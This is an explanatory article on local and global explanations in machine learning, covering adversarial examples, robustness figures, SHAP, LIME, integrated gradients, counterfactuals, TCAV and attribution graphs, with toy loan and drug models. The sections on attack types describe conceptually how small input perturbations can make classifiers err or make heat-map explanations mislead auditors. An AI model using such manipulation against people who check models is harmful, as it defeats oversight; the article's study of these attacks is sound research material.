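# Local and global explanations in machine learning, and why studies of adversarial examples concentrate on local ones

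## What are adversarial examples and explanations of predictions?

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "dog" or "lion" for a photograph, or "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category. Researchers have studied these errors for well over a decade, partly because they are a security problem and partly because they are odd, since the altered input usually looks the same as the original to a person. Over the same period, a separate field called explainable artificial intelligence has produced methods for finding out what a model's output depends on. Local explanations account for one prediction at a time, while global explanations describe the model's behaviour across many inputs. Work that brings the two fields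 together deals almost entirely with local explanations. Judging whether that is a sound choice requires a few definitions.

### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier takes in a list of numbers, x, called its input features. For a loan application, these might be income, age and existing debt. For an image, they are the brightness values of the pixels, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A colour photograph 224 pixels square, a common size in this research, has about 150,000 features.

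The classifier computes a score for each class from the features and predicts the class with the highest score. In most neural networks, a last step called softmax converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can treat them as probabilities. When there are only two classes, a single score f(x) is enough, and the prediction is "yes" if the score is above some threshold and "no" if it is below. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary. This boundary can be drawn as a line when there are two features. Nobody can draw it when there are 150,000, but an input can still be close to it or far away.

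The gradient, written ∇f(x), lists the rate at which the score changes with each feature while the other features stay fixed. An entry of 2 means that a tiny increase in that feature raises the score by about twice that amount, and a negative entry means that the score falls. These rates apply only to tiny changes around one particular input, and they may be quite different at another input. A linear model is the exception because its score is a weighted sum of the features, so its gradient is the list of weights and is the same everywhere.

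### Adversarial examples

Take an input x that the classifier gets right, and add a perturbation δ, which is a list of small changes, one for each feature. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, is no greater than a limit ε;
- the true class of the input is still what it was;
- the predicted class is different.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, formalize this definition and consider it meaningful only where the classifier classified the original input correctly. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one specific wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

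No formula captures the condition on the true class. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, reason that humans do not notice the perturbation, and therefore the true class stays the same. In practice, researchers use the limit ε as a substitute for human judgement, setting it low enough that a picture of a dog will obviously still be a picture of a dog. This works tolerably well for images. In a loan application, the true class would be something like whether the applicant goes on to repay, which nobody can see from the form, so the assumption that a small change to the application does not change the true class needs a separate argument.

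What counts as small depends on how one measures δ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three measures in wide use, which mathematicians call norms:

- The L0 norm is the number of features that change at all. A limit on it permits large changes, but only to a few features. (For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead of individual colour values.)
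- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ1² + … + δd²), where d is the number of features. It can stay low when a great many features change a little.
- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single feature. Every feature may change at once, as long as none of them changes by more than ε.

For example, a perturbation of (0.03, −0.04, 0) has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of 0.05 and an L∞ norm of 0.04.

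Most evaluations on images use the L∞ norm, with limits such as 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this limit lets every value move by up to eight levels. A limit is hard to interpret without knowing its norm. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per image. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5 that researchers commonly use on the same images. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a network misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no one can see. They also caution that none of these distances perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

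The idea is older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early instances back to 1988, and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left the classifier right about half the time, whereas much smaller deliberate perturbations made the network they were aimed at misclassify every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". The intention distinguishes them from accidental distortions such as blur or dust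 on the lens.

### How vulnerable classifiers remain

Researchers summarise a classifier's resistance with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within the limit. Since nobody can check every perturbation, testers run a strong attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

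An ordinary classifier has essentially no resistance to adversarial examples. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a conventionally trained model for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at an L∞ limit of 8/255. The best defended model on the same list has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Typical defended models are much less robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 models that use the most common defence, adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Their average robust accuracy under L∞ attacks was 53% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it was 47%, with a limit of only 4/255. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The ImageNet models were on average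 8.5 percentage points less accurate on these than ordinary models of the same design.

Even high-performing defended models make many errors under attack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, picked four such classifiers for ImageNet. The classifiers' accuracy was 71.0% to 79.7% on clean images and 42.2% to 62.3% under attack at 4/255.

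Even the best of these numbers should be treated with some caution. Bunzel gives 75.28% as the top result on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench ranks that model second because another attack lowers its score to 73.10%. The drop is small, but NIST describes a history of stronger attacks breaking published defences, including 13 in one study.

### Explanations of predictions

There are two broad ways to explain what a model does. One is to build a model that is interpretable by design, so that its own workings serve as the explanation. *Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025), a textbook chapter on interpretable machine learning, gives linear regression and decision trees as basic examples. With a short decision tree, anyone can follow the branches that led to a given answer. The other way is to train whatever model performs best and then apply a separate method to it, which produces a post-hoc explanation.

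Image classifiers generally require post-hoc methods, because a single prediction by a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow. However, the distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc methods is not entirely sharp. Molnar points out that multiplying each feature in a linear regression by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives the feature's Shapley value. Shapley values divide a prediction among the features, and textbooks normally class them as a post-hoc method.

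Vadillo and colleagues list several forms of post-hoc explanation: scores for individual features, comparisons with typical examples of the predicted class, and rules, including statements of what would have to be different for the prediction to change. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) write the explanation of a single prediction as g(f, x), a function of both the model f and the input x.

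Feature attribution is the form of explanation that matters most for adversarial examples. It gives each input feature a score for its part in the output. For an image, the scores make a heat map over the pixels. Perhaps the simplest attribution is the gradient, g(f, x) = ∇f(x), which gives a feature a large score if the model's output is sensitive to it at that input. Many other attribution methods divide the output among the features, so that the scores add up to f(x). The scores in a gradient are rates of change, which need not add up to any particular value.

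### Three kinds of attack

A post-hoc explanation is calculated separately from the prediction, so one can change without the other. An attacker who can alter the input can target the prediction, the explanation, or both.

| Attack | True class | Predicted class | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Same | Becomes wrong | May change, but the attacker does not control it |
| Explanation attack | Same | Same | Changes |
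| Joint attack | Same | Becomes wrong | The attacker steers it |

Unlike other adversarial attacks, an explanation attack doesn't cause the classifier to make a mistake. Baniecki and Biecek illustrate this with a picture of a dog. After an invisible change to the pixels, the classifier still labels the picture "dog", but the explanation, a heat map, highlights something else entirely. Anyone who relied on the heat map to check the model's reasoning would be misled.

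In a joint attack, the attacker controls both the predicted class and the explanation, either by changing the explanation or by keeping it as it was. Vadillo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the attackers produced a wrong class with a wrong explanation, and others in which they produced a wrong class but kept the original explanation. In an ordinary adversarial example, the attacker does not control the explanation.

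The vocabulary in the literature is not settled. Baniecki and Biecek use "adversarial example" both for small input changes that alter the prediction and for those that alter only the explanation. These have very different consequences for the model's users, so it is clearer to keep the term for cases where the prediction becomes wrong. Models that are interpretable by design can also be vulnerable to explanation attacks. Vadillo and colleagues mention an attack on classifiers that explain their decisions by comparing the input with typical examples. The attack changed the explanation but not the predicted class.

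### A toy loan model

All of these quantities are easy to compute by hand for a model with two features. Suppose that a lender has two facts about each applicant, x1 and x2, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes the score

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 0.05·sin(40·x2).

The lender approves the loan when the score is above 0.3. The score depends mostly on the first feature, x1, which could be income, and rises one for one with it. The second feature, x2, adds a sine wave that changes the score by at most 0.05 and repeats about every 0.16 units of x2. The decision boundary is therefore the wavy line x1 = 0.3 − 0.05·sin(40·x2), which stays between x1 = 0.25 and x1 = 0.35. The formula is unrealistic for a lender, but it has a score, a threshold and a boundary like any other classifier.

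Differentiating the score with respect to each feature in turn gives the gradient:

∇f(x1, x2) = (1, 2·cos(40·x2)).

The 2 comes from multiplying the height of the ripple, 0.05, by its frequency, 40. For an applicant at (0.5, 0), the sine term is 0, so the score is 0.5 and the lender approves the loan. The cosine of 0 is 1, so the gradient is (1, 2). Used as a feature attribution, this gradient assigns 1 to x1 and 2 to x2, which means the output is twice as sensitive to x2 as to x1 for this applicant.

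## What makes an explanation local or global?

The attribution (1, 2) is about one applicant. An applicant with a different x2 could have any gradient from (1, −2) to (1, 2), so the lender cannot tell from this attribution how much x2 matters to the model in general. For that, the lender needs an explanation with a wider scope. An explanation's scope is the range of inputs it is about, which can run from a single input to every input the model may ever receive.

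### Definitions of scope

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define global and local interpretability by what a person knows. Global interpretability means knowing which patterns are present in general, such as the key features that govern how galaxies form. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as why a loan application was rejected. Vadillo and colleagues instead classify the explanation method, calling it local if it characterises the prediction for each input individually and global if it shows the model's general reasoning, for instance by summarising when the model will predict a certain class.

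Other authors divide explanations more finely. In the section *Scope of Interpretability* of his textbook, Molnar separates understanding a whole model at once from understanding its parts, such as one weight in a linear model. He considers the first very hard to achieve for any model with more than a handful of parameters. He also distinguishes local explanations of one prediction from those of a group. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) treats scope as a continuum, with "semi-local" explanations of similar inputs in the middle.

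A global explanation can be written as G(f, P), where a population of inputs P replaces the single input x in g(f, x). If P contains only one input, the explanation is local. A global explanation also depends on which population is chosen, because a model can behave differently for a bank's existing customers than for the general public.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, use a stricter definition. A local query takes a model and an input, while a global query takes only the model, and its answer must hold for every possible input. One of their examples is a sufficient reason, a set of features that determines the prediction whatever values the other features take. In the toy loan model, x1 alone is a sufficient reason for approving the applicant at (0.5, 0), because the score cannot drop below 0.45 whatever x2 is. For an applicant with x1 = 0.3, the ripple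 can push the score to either side of the threshold, so x1 is not enough. A global sufficient reason must work for every applicant, so it has to include both features. In an average over all applicants, x2 would hardly seem to matter. Most of the global methods below take averages, so their results are not guaranteed to hold for every input.

Bassan and colleagues prove that whether explaining one prediction is easier than explaining a whole model depends on the type of model. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, finding small sufficient sets of features is harder globally than locally for linear models, but harder locally for decision trees and neural networks.

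Scope also depends on what one explains, not on what one uses to explain it. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) recommends stating both. Many local methods average over or sample from a dataset, called reference data. They may run the model on thousands of other inputs to explain just one output.

### Two meanings of "local"

An explanation can be called local because it is about one input, or because it is valid only in the neighbourhood of that input. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, is local in both ways. It works as follows:

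1. Divide the input into components that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing components at random. In an image, this means greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight of exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Close copies count for more.
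5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using no more than a fixed number of components.

The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The linear model is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one. It explains one prediction and only has to imitate the original model near the input for that prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

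The width of the neighbourhood can completely change the explanation for the same applicant. Suppose someone fits a straight line in this way to the toy loan model around (0.5, 0), sampling x2 from a bell curve centred on the applicant. (The formula also accepts values below 0.) With a standard deviation of 0.01, the slope for x2 is about 1.85, close to the gradient of 2. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the samples cover more than one full ripple, so the ups and downs cancel and the slope is less than 0.001.

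An explanation of a linear model can be local in one sense but not the other. Suppose another lender uses the score 0.6·x1 + 0.2·x2, and the average applicant has 0.5 on both features, for a score of 0.4. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the features' contributions, measured by their Shapley values, differ from person to person. If the features are independent, each contribution is the weight times the feature's distance from the average. For an applicant at (0.9, 0.5), x1 contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and x2 contributes nothing. For an applicant at (0.5, 0.1), x1 contributes nothing and x2 contributes −0.08. These contributions are local because each set is about one applicant, but the weights used to calculate them are valid far beyond that applicant's neighbourhood.

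The literature often conflates the two meanings. Molnar's example of a local explanation takes a single apartment of 100 square metres and checks how its predicted price changes as its size varies by up to 10 square metres either way. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) applies "local" both to LIME and to methods such as t-SNE, which arrange data by neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues classify Shapley values as local but integrated gradients as semi-local, although both methods explain one prediction by comparing it with other inputs.

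The notation g(f, x) indicates only that an explanation is about one input, x. It does not specify whether the explanation also holds for nearby inputs, which matters here because adversarial examples are nearby inputs.

### How local methods work

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to explain predictions under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the model's average output over the reference data, then reveals the features of the input one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output when it is revealed. Since the credit can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. With v(S) as the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, and d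 features in total, this gives

φi = Σ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i.

One example is the function min(x1, x2), which outputs the smaller of two numbers. The input is (1, 3), and an unknown feature counts as 0. Revealing x1 first leaves the output at min(1, 0) = 0, and revealing x2 then raises it to 1, so x2 gets all the credit. In the opposite order, x1 gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2.

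The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so programs estimate Shapley values by sampling, or by a weighted regression much like LIME's. They also have to define what it means not to know a feature. They can replace it with values from the reference data regardless of the other features, or only with values that are plausible given the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

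Integrated gradients address a weakness of the plain gradient, which can be zero even when a feature has made a large difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, though the output would be different without x. Their solution is to choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

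IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), and for the flat function, x gets the full credit of 1. For min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x1 is the smaller number all along the line, so integrated gradients give x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, whereas Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

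These methods give quite different attributions for the applicant at (0.5, 0) in the toy loan model. The Shapley values below assume reference data spread evenly over the whole range of both features, for which the average score is about 0.502.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Meaning of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | Rate of change at the input |
| Linear fit, narrow neighbourhood | 1 | 1.85 | Average slope close to the input |
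| Linear fit, wide neighbourhood | 1 | Almost 0 | Average slope over a wider area |
| Shapley values | 0 | −0.002 | Difference from the average score |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | Difference from the baseline score |

All five rows are correct. The Shapley values are close to zero because this applicant's score is nearly average, even though the model is sensitive to both features. Similar disagreements occur with real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

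Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the output to change, are not attributions at all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone whose loan application failed with an income of £30,000 and would have succeeded with £45,000. To find such a statement, they search for an input x′ that minimises

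λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input. They increase λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The result depends on the distance measure. For the toy applicant at (0.5, 0), if distance is the sum of the changes to each feature, the nearest input that the lender would refuse is (0.3, 0), which changes only x1. With straight-line distance, it is about (0.347, 0.109), which changes both features. Wachter and colleagues prefer a sum of changes, with each change divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data, because it tends to alter few features and so gives explanations that are easier to understand. When they tried straight-line distance on data about law students, the search produced fractional values for race, which the dataset coded as 0 or 1, so they had to restrict the variable to those two values.

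### How global methods work

Partial dependence is the model's average output when one feature stays fixed and the others vary as in the reference data. To find it for x1 = 0.7, one takes every applicant in the data, overwrites x1 with 0.7, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores:

PDj(v) = (1/n) Σ f(x⁽ⁱ⁾ with xj = v),

where the sum runs over the n inputs in the reference data. Repeating this for other values produces a curve. With the evenly spread reference data, the toy model's curve for x1 is a straight line from about 0 to about 1. The curve for x2 is a ripple between 0.45 and 0.55. The averaging has hidden nothing about x2 here, because the ripple is the same for every applicant. If half the applicants had the opposite ripple, the curve would be flat. One can also draw the curves of individual applicants before averaging, which are called individual conditional expectation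 curves. Each is a local explanation, since it is about one applicant, but it covers the feature's whole range.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The procedure is to shuffle the feature's values among the inputs, so that they no longer carry any information about the correct answer, and see how much worse the predictions get. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as a ratio:

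importance = expected loss after shuffling / expected loss before shuffling,

where the loss is a measure of the model's error. A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that its loss doubles without it. Suppose that the toy model predicts a numerical outcome that equals the score plus a random error with a variance of 0.01. Using squared error as the loss, the importance of x1 is about 17.7 and that of x2 is about 1.25. The gradient at (0.5, 0) had the features in the opposite order.

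A surrogate model can also be global. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that treat a neural network as a black box, record its outputs on many inputs and train a decision tree to reproduce them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and one measure of it is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network agree. For the toy model, a tree with the single rule "approve if x1 is above 0.3" agrees with the lender's decisions on about 97% of evenly spread applicants. The tree ignores x2, and all its errors are within 0.05 of the decision boundary.

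For images, it is rarely useful to know the general importance of one pixel, since a given pixel may show an ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, test for concepts instead. Their method, TCAV, could for example measure how much a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
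2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that the network computes at some intermediate layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the "concept activation vector" for stripes.
4. For each image of a zebra, calculate whether the network's zebra score rises or falls when the activations move slightly in that direction.

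The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the model's zebra score rises. Because any set of images yields some direction, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random images and discard concepts whose TCAV scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. Each measurement in step 4 is local, and only counting the results across images makes the explanation global.

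Feature visualisation explains a component of the network rather than its output. Starting from a random image, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation of a chosen neuron. The final image shows a pattern that strongly activates the neuron, such as fur or a texture. Kim and colleagues used the same technique to check their concept vectors, and obtained recognisable patterns for knitted fabric and corgis. Researchers class the result as global because it isn't tied to a particular input, but it does not describe how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs.

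### Regions, cohorts and classes

Many useful explanations cover more than one input but not all of them. TCAV is an example, although Kim and colleagues call it global. Its population P is a single class, and stripes may be important for zebras but not for any other class.

Another example is a rule that covers a region of inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe a successor to LIME called Anchors, which looks for if-then rules under which the prediction almost always stays the same. One such rule in the toy model is "if x1 is above 0.35, approve." The model approves every applicant the rule covers, and the rule covers 65% of evenly spread applicants.

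Cohort explanations divide a dataset into groups and explain each group separately. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have it. Overall, age is the more important feature. But dividing the patients into three groups shows that both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with few, and neither matters much for older patients. This pattern doesn't appear in the global average and would be hard to spot in a long list of individual explanations.

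The simplest way to explain a cohort of inputs is to average the local explanations of its members. Meng and colleagues object that methods such as SHAP and LIME also run the model on inputs outside the cohort, so two models that behave identically within it could receive different explanations. Their algorithm recalculates the local explanations using only data from the cohort, regroups the inputs so that the members of each cohort have similar explanations, and repeats both steps until the grouping stops improving. The result is a global explanation if there is only one cohort, and a set of local explanations if each input has its own.

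### Attribution graphs for language models

The same distinction applies to explanations of how language models work internally. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces its next word from one prompt. The method replaces parts of the network with units that tend to respond to recognisable concepts. The graph shows which units were active on the prompt and how strongly they influenced each other and the output. For a sentence asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph included a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

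An attribution graph is a local explanation, with the prompt as x. The calculation fixes the model's attention pattern, which controls how information moves between words, at its values for that prompt. A different prompt changes both the attention pattern and the set of active units.

A circuit that works the same way across prompts would be a global explanation, which is harder to establish than a local one. Some connections between units have the same strength for every prompt, so researchers could try to infer a general circuit from them. But many of these connections link units that are rarely active together, so they have little effect even when they are strong. Researchers can also draw graphs for many prompts and look for the parts that recur, but their conclusions then apply only to prompts similar to the ones they chose.

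## Which questions does each kind of explanation answer?

Whether an explanation should be local or global depends on the question. A refused loan applicant needs a local explanation, because an average over all applicants says little about why the model refused that application. One applicant's Shapley values are of little help to an auditor deciding whether a lender may keep using the model, which requires a global explanation. The table lists some typical questions.

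| Who asks | Question | Scope | Explanations that can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Why did the lender refuse this application? | Local | Feature attribution, sufficient reason |
| Refused applicant | What would have to change for the lender to approve it? | Local | Counterfactual explanation |
| Developer | Why did the model get this image wrong? | Local | Feature attribution |
| Developer | Why does the model do badly on older patients? | A group of inputs | Cohort explanation |
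| Auditor | Which features does the model rely on most? | Global | Permutation importance |
| Scientist | How does the average output change as one feature increases? | Global | Partial dependence |
| Regulator | Could an applicant's sex ever change the decision? | Global, with no exceptions | Global sufficient reason |

The regulator's question is unusual because a single case can prove that the answer is yes. One application where changing the sex changes the decision is enough. To answer no, the regulator has to rule out such a change for every possible applicant. For models with yes-or-no features, Bassan and colleagues prove that each feature either can change the prediction by itself for at least one input or is never needed to determine the prediction.

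Neither kind of explanation accounts for how the model came to behave as it does. *Scope of Interpretability* treats this as a separate question, whose answer depends on the training algorithm and the kinds of relationships it can learn. A developer who discovers that a model relies on a watermark will usually have to look at the training data to find out why.

### Legal rights to an explanation

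European law gives people a right to explanations of some individual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the ruling in case C-203/22, which still stands, concerns a customer whom a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit assessor actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be, and that is a local explanation. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 German judges held that the credit bureau SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. (If the weights are the same for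 everyone, that part of the explanation is global.) Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, adds a similar right. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affect someone, and it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amendments of July 2026 did not postpone Article 86 by name. However, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so people may not be able to use the new right before then.

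### How both can be right and disagree

Suppose that a model predicts how much a patient will benefit from a drug, using the formula

f(x1, x2) = x1·x2.

Here x1 is the dose, on a scale from −1 (low) to 1 (high), and x2 is +1 for patients with one genetic variant and −1 for patients with the other. The two variants are equally common, and doses are spread evenly over the scale in both groups.

The partial dependence on the dose is the average output when every patient gets the same dose v:

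PD1(v) = ½·v + ½·(−v) = 0.

The curve is flat, so on average the dose makes no difference. But the gradient with respect to x1 is x2, which is +1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half, so the dose makes a difference for every patient.

Both explanations are correct. A health authority that had to set one dose for everybody would need the flat curve, which shows that no choice of dose would change the average benefit. A doctor treating one patient needs the slope for that patient.

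The averaging causes the disagreement, and other global methods don't have this problem. Suppose the model's predictions are exactly right and the doses are then shuffled among the patients, as in permutation importance. The average squared error rises from 0 to 2/3. A model that predicted no benefit for anyone would have an error of only 1/3, so the dose matters a great deal. But permutation importance does not show whether a higher dose helps or harms. A separate partial dependence curve for each variant would show this, as two straight lines with slopes of +1 and −1. Drawing these curves requires knowing which feature to divide the patients by, which is easy with two features but can be very hard with hundreds.

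### Do local explanations add up to a global one?

A large collection of accurate local explanations does, in a sense, describe the whole model. But nobody can read a million explanations, so someone has to summarise them, and different methods of summarising leave out different things.

The most common summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020) use in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. It averages the absolute values of a feature's Shapley values over all inputs, so positive and negative contributions don't cancel. In the drug model, each feature's Shapley value is x1·x2/2. These values average 0, but their mean absolute value is 0.25 for both features.

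Without the signs, though, the summary doesn't show the direction of an effect or whether the effect depends on another feature. For the same patients, a second model, 0.5·x1 + 0.25·x2, has the same mean absolute SHAP values as the first, 0.25 and 0.25. Yet a higher dose helps everyone in the second model, while in the first it harms half of the patients.

The average also hides rare but large effects. A feature that contributes 10 to one prediction in a hundred, and nothing to the rest, gets the same mean absolute value as a feature that contributes 0.1 to every prediction. Lundberg and colleagues found such effects in a model of mortality risk, where some medical measurements had low importance overall but were extremely important for a few people. They therefore plot the individual values for each feature as well as the average. Such a plot would show that the drug model's contributions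 go in both directions, but it would not show that the direction depends on the patient's variant unless the analyst coloured the points by x2.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing people a few complete LIME explanations instead of an average. Their method, submodular pick, chooses a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the features that matter most across the dataset. At each step, it adds the input whose explanation covers the most remaining feature importance. This greedy selection guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. People see real cases, including the direction of each feature's effect and the other features in the same explanation. They do not see how common each case is, because a feature counts as covered once it appears in a single explanation. The method also ignores signs when it measures coverage. In the drug model, one patient's explanation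 will normally include both features, so a second patient adds nothing to the coverage, even if the dose has the opposite effect on that patient.

A third approach is to look for groups of similar explanations. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed a heat map for each image, shrank the maps to a common size and grouped them with a clustering algorithm. They applied this method to an older type of image classifier that had learned to recognise horses. The heat maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group of images, but in other groups they highlighted a source tag in the corner of the photograph, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier missed the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture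 of a car, it predicted "horse".

Clustering keeps the distinct strategies apart and shows how common each one is, which an average would not, but it hides the differences within each group. The result also depends heavily on what the algorithm counts as similar. The source tag was easy to find because it was always in much the same place, while a cue that moves around the image could end up scattered over many clusters. Someone still has to look at each cluster and guess what its heat maps have in common. For the source tag, the edited pictures confirmed that guess.

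### When does a global rule apply to one case?

The reverse inference, from the whole model to one case, is safe if the global explanation holds for every input. For example, a linear model gives income the same weight for every applicant. A rule without exceptions, such as "if x1 is above 0.35, approve" in the toy loan model, also applies to every applicant.

Partial dependence can also be safe to apply to one case if the feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features, as in the loan model. In the drug model, the effect does depend on other features, and the average curve has the wrong shape for everyone.

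An overall figure for a rule's faithfulness to a model can be very misleading for borderline cases. The rule "approve if x1 is above 0.3" agrees with the loan model on about 97% of all applicants, but on only about 68% of those with x1 between 0.25 and 0.35. These borderline applicants are probably the most likely to dispute a decision.

### Why a local explanation can be harder to find

Smaller sufficient reasons make better explanations. Bassan and colleagues therefore compare how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that determines the prediction for one input with how hard it is to find the smallest set that does so for every input.

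Their results for models with yes-or-no features are as follows:

| Model | Smallest local set | Smallest global set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows at a manageable rate as the model gets bigger. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, computer scientists believe no algorithm solves every case quickly. They believe Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems would remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

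Local sets are harder to find than global ones for decision trees and neural networks because one input can have a huge number of minimal sufficient sets, while a model has only one minimal global set. A set is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 21 criteria. For an applicant who meets all 21, any 11 of them form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 352,716 such sets.

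Minimal sets can also differ in size. Under the rule "approve if A is true, or if B and C are both true", an applicant for whom all three are true has two minimal sufficient sets, {A} and {B, C}. A natural way to find a small sufficient set is to start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as the rest are still enough. The result depends on the order. Trying to drop A first leads to {B, C}, while trying to drop B and C first leads to {A}. In general, being sure of finding the smallest set requires searching through a great many combinations.

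Global sets don't have this problem. A feature belongs in the minimal global set if changing that feature alone changes the prediction for at least one input. In the example, this is true of A, B and C, so the set contains all three. Each feature can be checked separately, and the order of the checks doesn't affect the result. For a decision tree, an algorithm can do each check quickly by comparing pairs of leaves, the end points of the tree's branches. Each check is still hard for a neural network, but programs that verify networks can work on them one at a time.

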